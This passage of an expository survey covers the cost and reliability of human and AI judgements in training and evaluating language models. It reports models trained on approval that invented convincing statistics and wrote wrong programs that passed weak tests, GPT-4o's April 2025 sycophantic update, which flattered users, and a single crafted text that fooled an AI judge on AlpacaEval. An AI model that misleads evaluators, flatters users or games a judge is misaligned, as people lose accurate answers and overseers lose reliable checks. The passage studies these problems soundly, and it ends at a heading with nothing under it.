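People approved the models' outputs more often, but the models became barely more accurate. With the first reward, the evaluators' overall error rate on the questions rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

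Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The evaluators used their full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and after training they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote more tests. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and it invented evidence, including statistics, that people found more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of them.

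The programming result is weaker evidence about human approval than the other two, because the reward did not come from people. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because the students usually wrote only two or three simple tests per program. Its correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two students' verdicts (0.63). The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were tight. Evaluators with an hour might have caught many of the errors, but people who vote on a chatbot's answer rarely spend even three minutes on it.

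### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thinks this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and a click records whether they liked it at that moment. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

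Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The model also did well on standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the experts' unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

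By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the problem in early use. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before a release. Problems of behaviour or personality can now block a release even if users like the model in trials.

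OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no figures. The update combined several changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the clicks contributed. Still, the trial clearly shows approval failing as a test of quality. The judgements of expert testers and people who used the model for longer revealed the problem, so the episode is evidence against quick approval more than against human judgement in general.

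### Selective testing in arena rankings

Companies can also optimise for approval by choosing which model to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two unnamed models. The site let companies enter unreleased models under false names, see their ratings privately and publish only the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

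If a company tests several models and publishes only the best rating, that rating will tend to be too high even if the models are equally good. Suppose a company enters several copies of one model with a true rating of 1,200, and chance shifts each copy's measured rating by about 10 points. The best of 10 copies will score about 1,215 on average, and the best of 27 about 1,220. With four times as many votes per copy, chance would shift the ratings half as much, and the company would gain half as many points.

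To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other developers between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only the better of two scores benefits from this noise. LMArena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues had reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 private models in a simulation, though elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points from 20. LMArena replied that such figures depend on how much the simulated models differ,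 which the researchers had chosen. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in after release.

New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. If the private models really differ, the company will usually release one that visitors like better, and its advantage will last. LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on why visitors prefer the model. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes LMArena's statement that Meta's Llama 4 entry was customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the publicly available version to the site.

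Singh and colleagues also argue that companies with many models on the site receive more of its visitors' requests, which they can use for training. In an experiment, they kept the amount of training data fixed and increased the share of arena data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test built from arena requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that an AI judge had scored this test, so the result does not show how people would vote. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard.

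The researchers wanted the site to publish every private score and to limit each company to perhaps three private models at a time. LMArena instead promised to mark some scores as provisional until enough people had voted after the release. By September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* applied this mark to any score based on votes cast before a model's release. The site, now called Arena, still has this rule. However, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several versions, see the results in private and withdraw a model. The mark addresses the role of luck in a score, but the unpublished scores remain secret. Willison had criticised the operators' first reply for avoiding the issue of unpublished scores.

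### Possible remedies

The usual remedy for over-optimisation is to stop periodically, ask people to compare the policy's new outputs, and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate that if $k$ such rounds split the distance $d$ equally, the final gain in true quality is $b\,d \log k$ larger than with a single round. In the reinforcement learning example, a single round had lost its whole gain by $d = 7.4$. Two rounds over the same distance would give a gain of about 2.6, nearly twice the most one round could achieve. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test. Fresh judgements also cannot remove a fault that people miss, such as the invented statistics in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

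A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping training early. For a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy's score but did not measurably improve the gold score, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Developers still have to find the right limit, and a cautious limit prevents real improvements as well as false ones. Like fresh judgements, the penalty does not correct an annotator's mistake.

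Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust outputs on which they disagree. Suppose three reward models score a plain summary at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a strange one at 4.5, 4.0 and −1.0. The strange summary has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0, but its lowest score is far worse, so a policy trained on the lowest score would learn to write the plain one. Rafailov and colleagues mention a related method, which subtracts a penalty when the reward model is uncertain. These methods fail when the models share a fault, as they may if all were trained on the same comparisons. If annotators tended to choose longer summaries, every model could learn to overrate length, and agreement between the models would not show that their scores were right.

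Rewarding correctness directly is the best-supported remedy for errors that people miss. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers and the full sets of programming tests. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This supports the case for automatic metrics, but only where the check is thorough. Training on the two-test reward, which was also automatic, produced incorrect programs that passed the tests and fooled the students.

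Misleading outputs can be hard to detect after training. Wen and colleagues tested a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In earlier work, the method had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. It did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' model, which nobody had trained to mislead.

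Many requests have no correct answer that a program can look up. It can check the dose in a medicine leaflet against the prescription, but not a reply to someone who is angry with a friend. For such requests, developers can keep some human judgements out of training and use them only as a check, preferably from people who have more time or knowledge than the users whose clicks supply the reward. OpenAI had expert testers check an update to GPT-4o in this way, but released it anyway because user approval was easier to measure.

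## How many judgements are needed and what they cost

Fresh comparisons during training and a separate group of careful testers both help against over-optimisation, but both require more human judgements. How many judgements are needed depends on their purpose. An evaluation needs enough to rule out chance as the explanation for a difference between models, and far more if the models are close in quality. In training, each extra judgement helps less than the one before.

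### Sample sizes for comparing two models

Suppose annotators compare the outputs of models A and B on $n$ requests. Researchers usually call a difference in wins significant if two equally good models would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. For equally good models, the observed win rate has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ and falls within 1.96 standard errors of 50% in 95% of tests. A must therefore win more than $0.5 + 0.98/\sqrt{n}$ of the comparisons to be significantly better.

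The test should also be likely to detect a real difference. The probability that it does so is its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The observed win rate varies around $p$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and in 80% of tests it is at most 0.84 standard errors below $p$. Setting that point equal to the threshold for significance and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{0.98 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

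The top of the fraction is close to 1.4 for any two models of similar quality, so halving the margin over 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons:

| True win rate | Difference in Elo rating | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 108 | 85 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |

Ties raise the number of comparisons needed because they favour neither model. If a fifth of the comparisons are ties, it takes 975 comparisons to get 780 clear choices. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* warns that good models may differ on very few examples, so ties are likely to become more common as models improve.

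### Underpowered studies

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A study with 100 people has a better than 80% chance of detecting the preference, but one with 25 people has only about a 30% chance. Any study of 25 people that does detect the preference also overstates it, because the result is significant only if at least 18 of them (72%) choose the better system. If journals publish mainly significant results, readers will overestimate how much new models have improved.

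For designs too complicated for a simple formula, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. Researchers assume a true difference, generate thousands of artificial datasets from it, run the planned test on each, and count how often the test finds a significant difference in the right direction. Choosing a realistic difference is hard, so Card and colleagues suggest trying a range.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* concludes that the most typical design for a human rating study is too small to detect the small differences researchers often look for. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a survey in which the median human evaluation used 100 generated texts. In 100 comparisons, a model has to win at least 61 for a significant result, and a model with a true win rate of 55% will do so only about 13% of the time. A study of this size that finds "no significant difference" is therefore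 very weak evidence that two models are equally good.

Automatic metrics have the same problem to a lesser degree. Card and colleagues estimate that a typical translation test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a difference of one BLEU point. But enlarging the test set is a one-off expense, whereas additional human judgements have to be paid for again with each new model.

### Why repeated judgements count for less

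The formula for $n$ assumes that the comparisons are independent. They are not if the same annotator makes many of them, because someone who likes long answers will favour the wordier model every time. They are also not independent if several people judge the same pair of outputs. When each annotator or pair accounts for $m$ judgements, and any two of those have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ judgements are worth only

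$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones.

To compare two models, it is much better to ask one person about each of 800 requests than to ask eight people about each of 100, because judgements of the same pair of outputs are correlated. Stiennon and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44 if each model wins about half the comparisons. At that correlation, eight judgements on each of 100 pairs would give as much information as about 196 independent judgements, and even an unlimited number of judgements of those pairs would be equivalent to only 227. Repeated judgements are worth paying for when the verdict on a single output matters, as with a medicine leaflet, or when researchers want to study disagreement itself.

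HYPE, the real-or-fake test, shows the effect of using the same annotators repeatedly. In its test of large portraits from truncated StyleGAN, thirty evaluators each judged 100 images and misclassified 27.6% overall. If all 3,000 judgements had been independent, the standard error would have been 0.8 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues estimated it at 2.4 points by resampling the evaluators, so the 3,000 judgements gave only as much precision as about 350 independent ones. Some people are much better than others at spotting fakes, and showing the same 30 people more images does not remove that source of error. Halving the standard error would take about 120 evaluators.

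### What an evaluation costs

HYPE was still cheap, because evaluators could judge an image at a glance, which is rarely possible with a long text. Testing one model with 30 evaluators cost about \$60 in the untimed version, or 2 cents per judgement, and about \$360 in the longer timed version. Zhou and colleagues compared groups of 10 to 120 evaluators and chose 30 because the uncertainty began to level off at around that size.

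For text, the cost also depends on the form of judgement. Popp, Keck and colleagues, in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, had people evaluate the same eight texts from four language models in different ways. Rating each text took 26 minutes on average, while comparing every text with every other took 61 minutes, because eight texts make 28 pairs. The researchers then estimated how many people a full study of the four models would need, at €12 an hour:

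| Method | People needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rating each text on a scale | 32 | €169 |
| Choosing the best and worst of four texts | 285 | €2,179 |
| Saying whether each text meets a criterion | 382 | €2,492 |
| Comparing every pair of texts | 299 | €3,673 |

These estimates are rough because only five people tried each method, and the number needed depends on how large a difference those five happened to find. The study also used the most laborious kind of pairwise comparison, which covers every pair, whereas an arena ranking doesn't need to. The choice of method also affects the ranking, so a cheaper method may not be able to replace a more expensive one. GPT-4 came first under all four methods, but the order of the other models varied considerably.

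### How many judgements developers train on

Datasets for training have grown from a few thousand judgements to more than a million. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected the comparisons for *ImageReward* over two months with annotators from a professional company. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) employed 50 annotators and 7 people to check the annotations. Annotators for *HPSv3* (2025) compared every pair of images for each request. Language-model developers rarely publish such figures, but Meta reported 1,418,091 comparisons of its own for Llama 2 in 2023, one of the largest totals any developer has disclosed.

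| Source | Outputs | Judgements | Who gave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Böhm and colleagues | Summaries | 2,500 summaries rated | Five crowdworkers per summary |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 64,832 | Trained annotators, over thousands of hours |
| Xu and colleagues | Images | 136,892 | Annotators from a professional company |
| Pick-a-Pic | Images | About 584,000 | Visitors to a website |
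| Wu and colleagues | Images | 798,090 | 57 contract workers |
| *HPSv3* | Images | Over 1 million | Recruited annotators |
| Meta, for Llama 2 | Chatbot answers | 1,418,091 | Paid annotators |

The totals are less comparable than they look because some include many pairs from the same ranking or request. Wu and colleagues' 798,090 pairs come from about 111,500 rankings. For the training set, one person ranked four images for each of 107,515 requests, and every ranking yields six pairs. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C has already implied that A is better than C, so the third pair adds no information. For the test set, ten people ranked each group of images. Xu and colleagues' 136,892 pairs come from 8,878 requests, or about 15 pairs per request. In Pick-a-Pic, according to Wu and colleagues, 34.9% of the entries use requests that occur more than 50 times. Each of Stiennon and colleagues'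 comparisons, however, was a separate choice between two summaries.

More data improves a reward model slowly. When Stiennon and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 8,000 to 64,000, each doubling raised the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, while each doubling of the model's size raised it by about 1.8 points. At that rate, a gain of 5 points would take about 23 times as much data. When Xu and colleagues used eight times as many requests, accuracy rose only from 63.07% to 65.14%. That may be close to the highest accuracy possible, because two of their annotators agreed just 65.3% of the time, and no reward model can predict choices that differ unpredictably from person to person.

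Stiennon and colleagues also tried removing doubtful judgements, which usually made the reward model worse. Judgements that annotators were unsure of were less useful than confident ones but still helped, and leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others didn't help. These results favour collecting many imperfect judgements over a few careful ones for training, at least when the annotators are already trained and supervised. They don't apply to mistakes that most annotators share.

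### A limit on the gain from more comparisons

Accuracy is only a means to better outputs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculate how much a policy's outputs can improve with a given number of comparisons. In their model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A request makes a share $p$ of these responses relevant. The developer has $M$ comparisons, chosen without knowing which responses are good, and lets the policy move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the original model. The average gain in quality over the original model then satisfies

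$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

so it grows roughly as the square root of $K$ or of $\log M$, whichever is smaller.

The proof derives a separate limit from each quantity. For the KL divergence, it uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity $f$ under the new policy is at most $K + \log \mathbb{E}[e^f]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average under the original model. Let $f$ be $t$ times the difference between a response's quality and the average quality. The original model chooses without regard to quality, so the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

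$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive $t$. The right-hand side is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given request. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gives average quality in expectation. The policy therefore cannot do better than pick the best relevant response that annotators have seen. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. This limit grows very slowly, from 3.0 standard deviations for 100 draws to 4.3 for 10,000.

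Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this limit. The developer ranks about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses by having annotators compare every pair. The policy then favours the highest-ranked relevant response as strongly as the KL budget allows. With large budgets, this achieves at least the limit divided by about $\sqrt{2}$, even when annotators sometimes make random errors.

If the KL budget is large enough not to matter and every response is relevant to every request, going from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 raises $\log M$ from 9.2 to 13.8 and the limit on the gain by about 22%. Raising the limit another 22% would take a billion comparisons. If only one response in a thousand is relevant, the limit is lower but data helps more, and the same hundredfold increase raises it from about 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations, or 58%. If the KL budget were also limited to 5, however,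 the limit would stop rising at about 74,000 comparisons. A developer would then have to let the policy move further from the original model to benefit from more comparisons.

The theory assumes that the quality of each response is independent of all the others, which is a serious weakness. A real reward model can learn from one comparison that invented facts make a summary worse and apply this to summaries nobody has compared. The proof does not show that the same limit applies to such a model, so the case that the law holds in practice depends on experiments.

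Aouad and colleagues tested it with a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators. The large model compared pairs of responses to 1,000 requests from Arena users, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each smaller model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to new requests, and the researchers recorded the highest gain in quality it reached, as scored by the large model. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the gain, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line.

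The results are good evidence that gains flatten out, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve based on $\log M$ without the square root explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest reward model, and it fitted slightly better than the predicted curve when the researchers added random errors to the comparisons. The predicted curve was clearly better only for larger reward models trained on comparisons without errors. The researchers selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and they leave tests with real people to future work.

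### Choosing what to compare

If extra comparisons add little, developers can try to choose more informative ones. When the reward model already scores two summaries far apart, comparing them will usually confirm its prediction. Comparing summaries whose scores are uncertain can change the model's scores much more. The law above assumes that the developer picks all the pairs in advance, so it doesn't cover choosing new pairs based on earlier answers.

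*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested such a method at Google DeepMind on a language model with 9 billion parameters. The program collects choices in batches of 64 and updates the reward model and the policy after each batch. The reward model has several scoring networks, and the program uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty to select which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched a standard procedure that used 200,000 choices between the original model's outputs, all collected before training began.

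The new method needed fewer choices only partly because of how it selected pairs. It also updated the policy continuously and slightly strengthened the training signal for every response, which kept performance from collapsing. The choices came from a simulated annotator, a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also judged the final results. People might respond differently, and the test could not reveal faults that the simulator did not detect. Asghari and colleagues expect 1 million choices with their method to match 1 billion with the standard one, but that is an extrapolation far beyond their data. They estimate that earlier work reduced the number of choices needed by a factor of two to five.

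The method would also make the annotators' work harder to organise. A developer who needs 20,000 choices in batches of 64 has to wait more than 300 times for people to answer, while expensive computers stand idle or do other work. Stiennon and colleagues avoided this by sending annotators large batches and retraining only after the answers came back.

Choosing which texts people rate can also reduce the cost of evaluation. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to check whether an AI judge agrees with people when there is money for only a few human ratings. A program first has several other AI models rate every text. It then draws 20 random samples of texts and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them over the whole collection. People rate only that sample. The idea is that a sample typical of the judge's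 agreement with other models is probably also typical of its agreement with people.

Across 15 datasets, this method reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% compared with a random sample, and it needed 32.5% fewer human ratings to reach the same accuracy. Unell and colleagues estimated that it saved up to \$1,041.67 on a set of medical texts. The method loses its advantage if the AI models all miss the same problems, because a sample that is typical according to the models may then leave out the texts on which people would disagree with the judge.

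### Pay and spending

Hourly pay for annotators varies more than a hundredfold. Zhou and colleagues budgeted for about \$12 an hour and Popp and colleagues for €12. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than \$85 an hour on average. Unell and colleagues cite a rate of up to \$500 an hour for oncologists. Difficult judgements also take longer, so the price of a judgement varies even more than the hourly rate. The following table assumes 2 minutes for a crowdworker, 10 minutes for a professional and an hour for a specialist:

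| Annotator | Price per comparison | Detecting a 55% win rate | Detecting a 52% win rate | Training set of 65,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworker, \$12 an hour | \$0.40 | \$310 | \$2,000 | \$26,000 |
| Professional, \$85 an hour | \$14 | \$11,000 | \$69,000 | \$920,000 |
| Specialist, \$500 an hour | \$500 | \$390,000 | \$2.5 million | \$32.5 million |

A university group can afford the first row, and it can save more by using the datasets that Stiennon, Xu, Wu and their colleagues published. For the most part, only companies can afford to train on professional judgement. Even a single evaluation can be expensive. GDPval's graders made 1,980 comparisons per model and spent over an hour on each, which would cost at least \$168,000 at \$85 an hour. When specialists are needed, it makes sense to have them check a model rather than supply all its training data.

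Large developers also get some judgements almost for free, because millions of people use their products and some click a thumbs-up or choose between two answers. Smaller laboratories can't collect nearly as many. But quick reactions like these contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, so a company that wants careful judgements still has to pay for them.

The industry that supplies human data is large. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI, which sells such data to AI developers, had revenue of more than \$1 billion in 2024, and that its rival Scale AI had \$870 million. Mercor, another supplier, said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors over \$1.5 million a day, or about \$550 million a year. These sums also cover work such as writing example answers, tasks and rubrics, so they overstate what developers spend on judgements alone.

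Some of the savings come at the workers' expense. In January 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home between about \$1.32 and \$2 an hour, while OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, \$12.50 an hour for the work. Sama said workers could earn up to \$3.74 an hour. Some workers told the magazine the material had left them mentally scarred. They were helping to build a filter for harmful text, not comparing answers, but developers also need people to judge harmful outputs when they train a model to avoid them.

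Paying by the piece can also push wages below the advertised rate. HYPE's evaluators received 2 cents for each image they classified correctly, so someone who spent 10 minutes on 100 images earned \$12 an hour only by getting every one right. Evaluators therefore earned less when the generator was better. With truncated StyleGAN's small celebrity pictures, they misclassified about half the images, which would bring their pay down to about \$6 an hour. Karpinska and colleagues paid a fixed price per story, so careful readers who took longer also earned less per hour.

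Stiennon and colleagues paid their annotators by the hour rather than per comparison, which removes the incentive to rush. Raising wages from \$2 to \$12 an hour would add about \$22,000 to the cost of 65,000 comparisons that take two minutes each. That is a serious expense for a university group but very little for a company that trains leading models.

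## Whether AI judges can supply the judgements

A language model can compare two summaries in seconds, for a small fraction of what even the cheapest annotator costs. Supporters of AI judges also claim that a judge can work without reference outputs, and that a developer can switch it from translations to legal letters by changing the prompt. It can also write out its reasons, which an annotator who clicks on one of two answers usually doesn't.

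Supporters' most important claim is that AI judges agree with people. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers with those of human experts on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups. When they left out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. Supporters argue that if one expert is an acceptable judge, so is a model that agrees with experts as often as they agree with one another.

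### Prompts and rubrics

A judge's prompt usually contains the user's request, one or two outputs, the criteria, and the form the verdict should take, such as a mark from 1 to 5. It may also include a reference output. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes such a judge as a function $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, which turns an output $x$ and the context $C$ into a verdict $\hat{y}$. Developers can get finer scores by averaging the marks, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. If it gives 20% to a 3, 50% to a 4 and 30% to a 5, the average is 4.1, which separates the output from others that would also have received a 4.

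A rubric replaces one broad question with many narrow ones. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians helped to write. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the model GPT-4.1 decides whether a response meets it. Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for advising the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted and −6 for suggesting an antacid. A response that advises calling an ambulance but suggests an antacid earns 4 of 15 possible points, or 27%. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on whether responses met the criteria about as well as physicians agreed with one another.

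The result still depends on who writes the criteria. If a language model writes them, applies them and also produced the outputs, its blind spots affect every step. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) proposes that people decide what a good answer must contain and that the AI judge only looks for it. In the prototype, an expert reads anonymous outputs in random order, highlights important passages and makes notes. A language model rewords each note as a question that can be checked, and the expert marks it as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. The program then shows which outputs would match, so the expert can fix a question that is too broad or too narrow. The paper does not test whether the tool leads to better evaluations.

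### AI verdicts in training

In December 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method in which people write a list of principles instead of judging which outputs are harmful. The model answers harmful requests, criticises its answers according to a principle and rewrites them. The developers then train it on the rewritten answers. Next, the model produces pairs of answers, and a language model chooses the one in each pair that fits a principle better. The developers train a reward model on these choices and use it for reinforcement learning, as in the Reddit experiment. Anthropic still used human judgements of helpfulness.

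Harrison Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI and human feedback in 2023, partly on the same Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a policy trained on AI choices to those of an imitation model 71% of the time, and preferred those of a policy trained on human choices to the imitation model's 73% of the time. In direct comparisons, people liked the two policies about equally. When the task was to avoid harmful replies, people rated 88% of replies harmless from the policy trained on AI choices and 76% from the one trained on human choices. Because people made the final judgements, these results are good evidence that AI choices can replace human ones for short texts that readers can easily assess.

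According to *Agent-as-a-Judge*, developers have since adopted AI verdicts for reward models, filtering synthetic training data and other parts of training. The reward can also come from a rubric. An AI judge checks each output against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the output meets. In 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI reported that training with rubric rewards gave better results on HealthBench than training with a reward based on one overall AI rating. But an AI judge also scores HealthBench, so part of the gain could come from the model learning to satisfy AI judges.

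An AI judge is still a proxy for human judgement, and a policy can over-optimise it as it can a reward model. In 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed how far an AI judge's verdicts can differ from a person's. They wrote a single text designed to confuse the judge and submitted it as the answer to every request on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark scored by GPT-4. The text achieved a win rate of 86.5%, although it answered none of the requests and a person would have rejected it at once.

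### Agreement on different tasks

The 85% agreement on MT-Bench does not hold for every task. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study of 21 aspects of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.17 to 0.86. An average over all the aspects would have hidden the ones on which the models barely agreed with the experts.

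An AI judge's agreement with human raters can depend as much on the wording of its instructions as on the task. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) had language models rate a shopping chatbot's replies for toxicity, on a scale where 5 meant harmless. With a short rubric, Qwen 3.5 9B had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.398 with the human ratings, which is worse than chance. With the annotators' full guidelines, its alpha was 0.757. Llama 3.1 8B's alpha rose from −0.539 to 0.644, partly because the model had read the scale backwards with the short rubric. For bias and personalisation, however, the full guidelines helped some models and harmed others.

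Janusko and colleagues then trained the judges on 9,615 replies that people had rated. They learned 32 vectors to place in front of each prompt and left the models themselves unchanged. Agreement rose in all 12 combinations of model and criterion, and the trained Qwen beat two larger commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra, on all three criteria. That comparison favours the trained judge, because the commercial models received only the short rubric and the researchers picked the better of two training variants by its results on the test set. The experiment still shows that human labels can make a small judge much more accurate, though it took thousands of them.

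Agreement on preferences is also weak evidence that a judge can recognise a correct answer. JudgeBench, introduced in 2024, contains pairs of answers in which only one is objectively right. GPT-4o chose the right one only slightly more often than chance. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering, was right about 75% of the time. This weakness has therefore shrunk as models have improved, although the models being judged have improved too.

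### Order, length and self-preference

Some of an AI judge's errors depend on the order in which it sees the answers. In the MT-Bench study, when Zheng and colleagues swapped the order, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only about two-thirds of cases, and weaker judges were less consistent. Lin Shi and colleagues confirmed in 2025, with more than 150,000 judgements by 15 models, that these order effects are systematic. They are strongest when the answers are close in quality, which is also when developers most need a judge. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count a win only if the two verdicts agree.

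Length bias is harder to correct. When Zheng and colleagues padded answers with reworded repetitions, Claude and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so in about 9% of cases. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting a judge's scores for length does not always help. On SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, longer summaries got better ratings, with a correlation of 0.79, and the correction made the judge worse at finding the best ones. It helped only on a dataset where length was unrelated to quality, so a developer needs human ratings to know whether to use it.

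Judges may also favour their own outputs. This bias is hard to prove, because a strong model's own answer may be the better one. In 2025, Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues used questions with checkable answers to separate bias from justified preference. Stronger models were better judges overall, and much of their apparent self-preference was justified, but they still sometimes preferred their own answers when these were wrong. Using a judge from another developer reduces the bias, though models trained on similar data may share preferences.

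Newer models still have these problems. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decision-making, reports that a frontier model used as a judge reproduced the biases described in earlier work, although it tested only one such model. Judges can also be inconsistent. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that GPT-4o mini, at a common setting for randomness, reversed 8% of its verdicts when given the same question again. Repeating the question and averaging the results reduces this random error but does not reduce a preference for long answers.

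### Agreement and validity

An AI judge can agree well with people's ratings of empathy without measuring empathy. If it rates empathy mainly by counting apologies, it will agree with people on a test set where the more empathic replies happen to contain more apologies. It will then also give high marks to a new chatbot that apologises in every sentence.

Khaoula Chehbouni and colleagues raised this problem in 2025 in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, which questions whether AI judges are good substitutes for people, whether they are capable evaluators, and whether they are as scalable and cheap as supporters assume. Kim draws on their work to argue that high agreement between a judge and a person does not establish that both are rating the same thing. The follow-up, *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), argues that AI judges make evaluation so easy that researchers skip defining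 what they want to measure. A summary that informs a doctor's decision and a summary of book reviews need different criteria, but studies of AI judges rarely state the intended use.

Their remedy is a list of 45 questions for researchers to answer about who the evaluation is for, how they chose and validated the criteria, what the criteria miss, which prompts they tried, and what harm a wrong result could do. Answering them would not make a judge more accurate, but it would expose some bad designs. For example, a researcher who had to explain how counting apologies measures empathy would probably see that it is a poor measure.

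Defenders of AI judges can reply that human ratings often have the same fault. The annotators in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more factual errors when an answer sounded confident, and an AI judge that agreed with them perfectly would have missed the same errors. Chehbouni and colleagues' questions are therefore just as useful for a human evaluation.

### Correcting AI ratings with a few human ones

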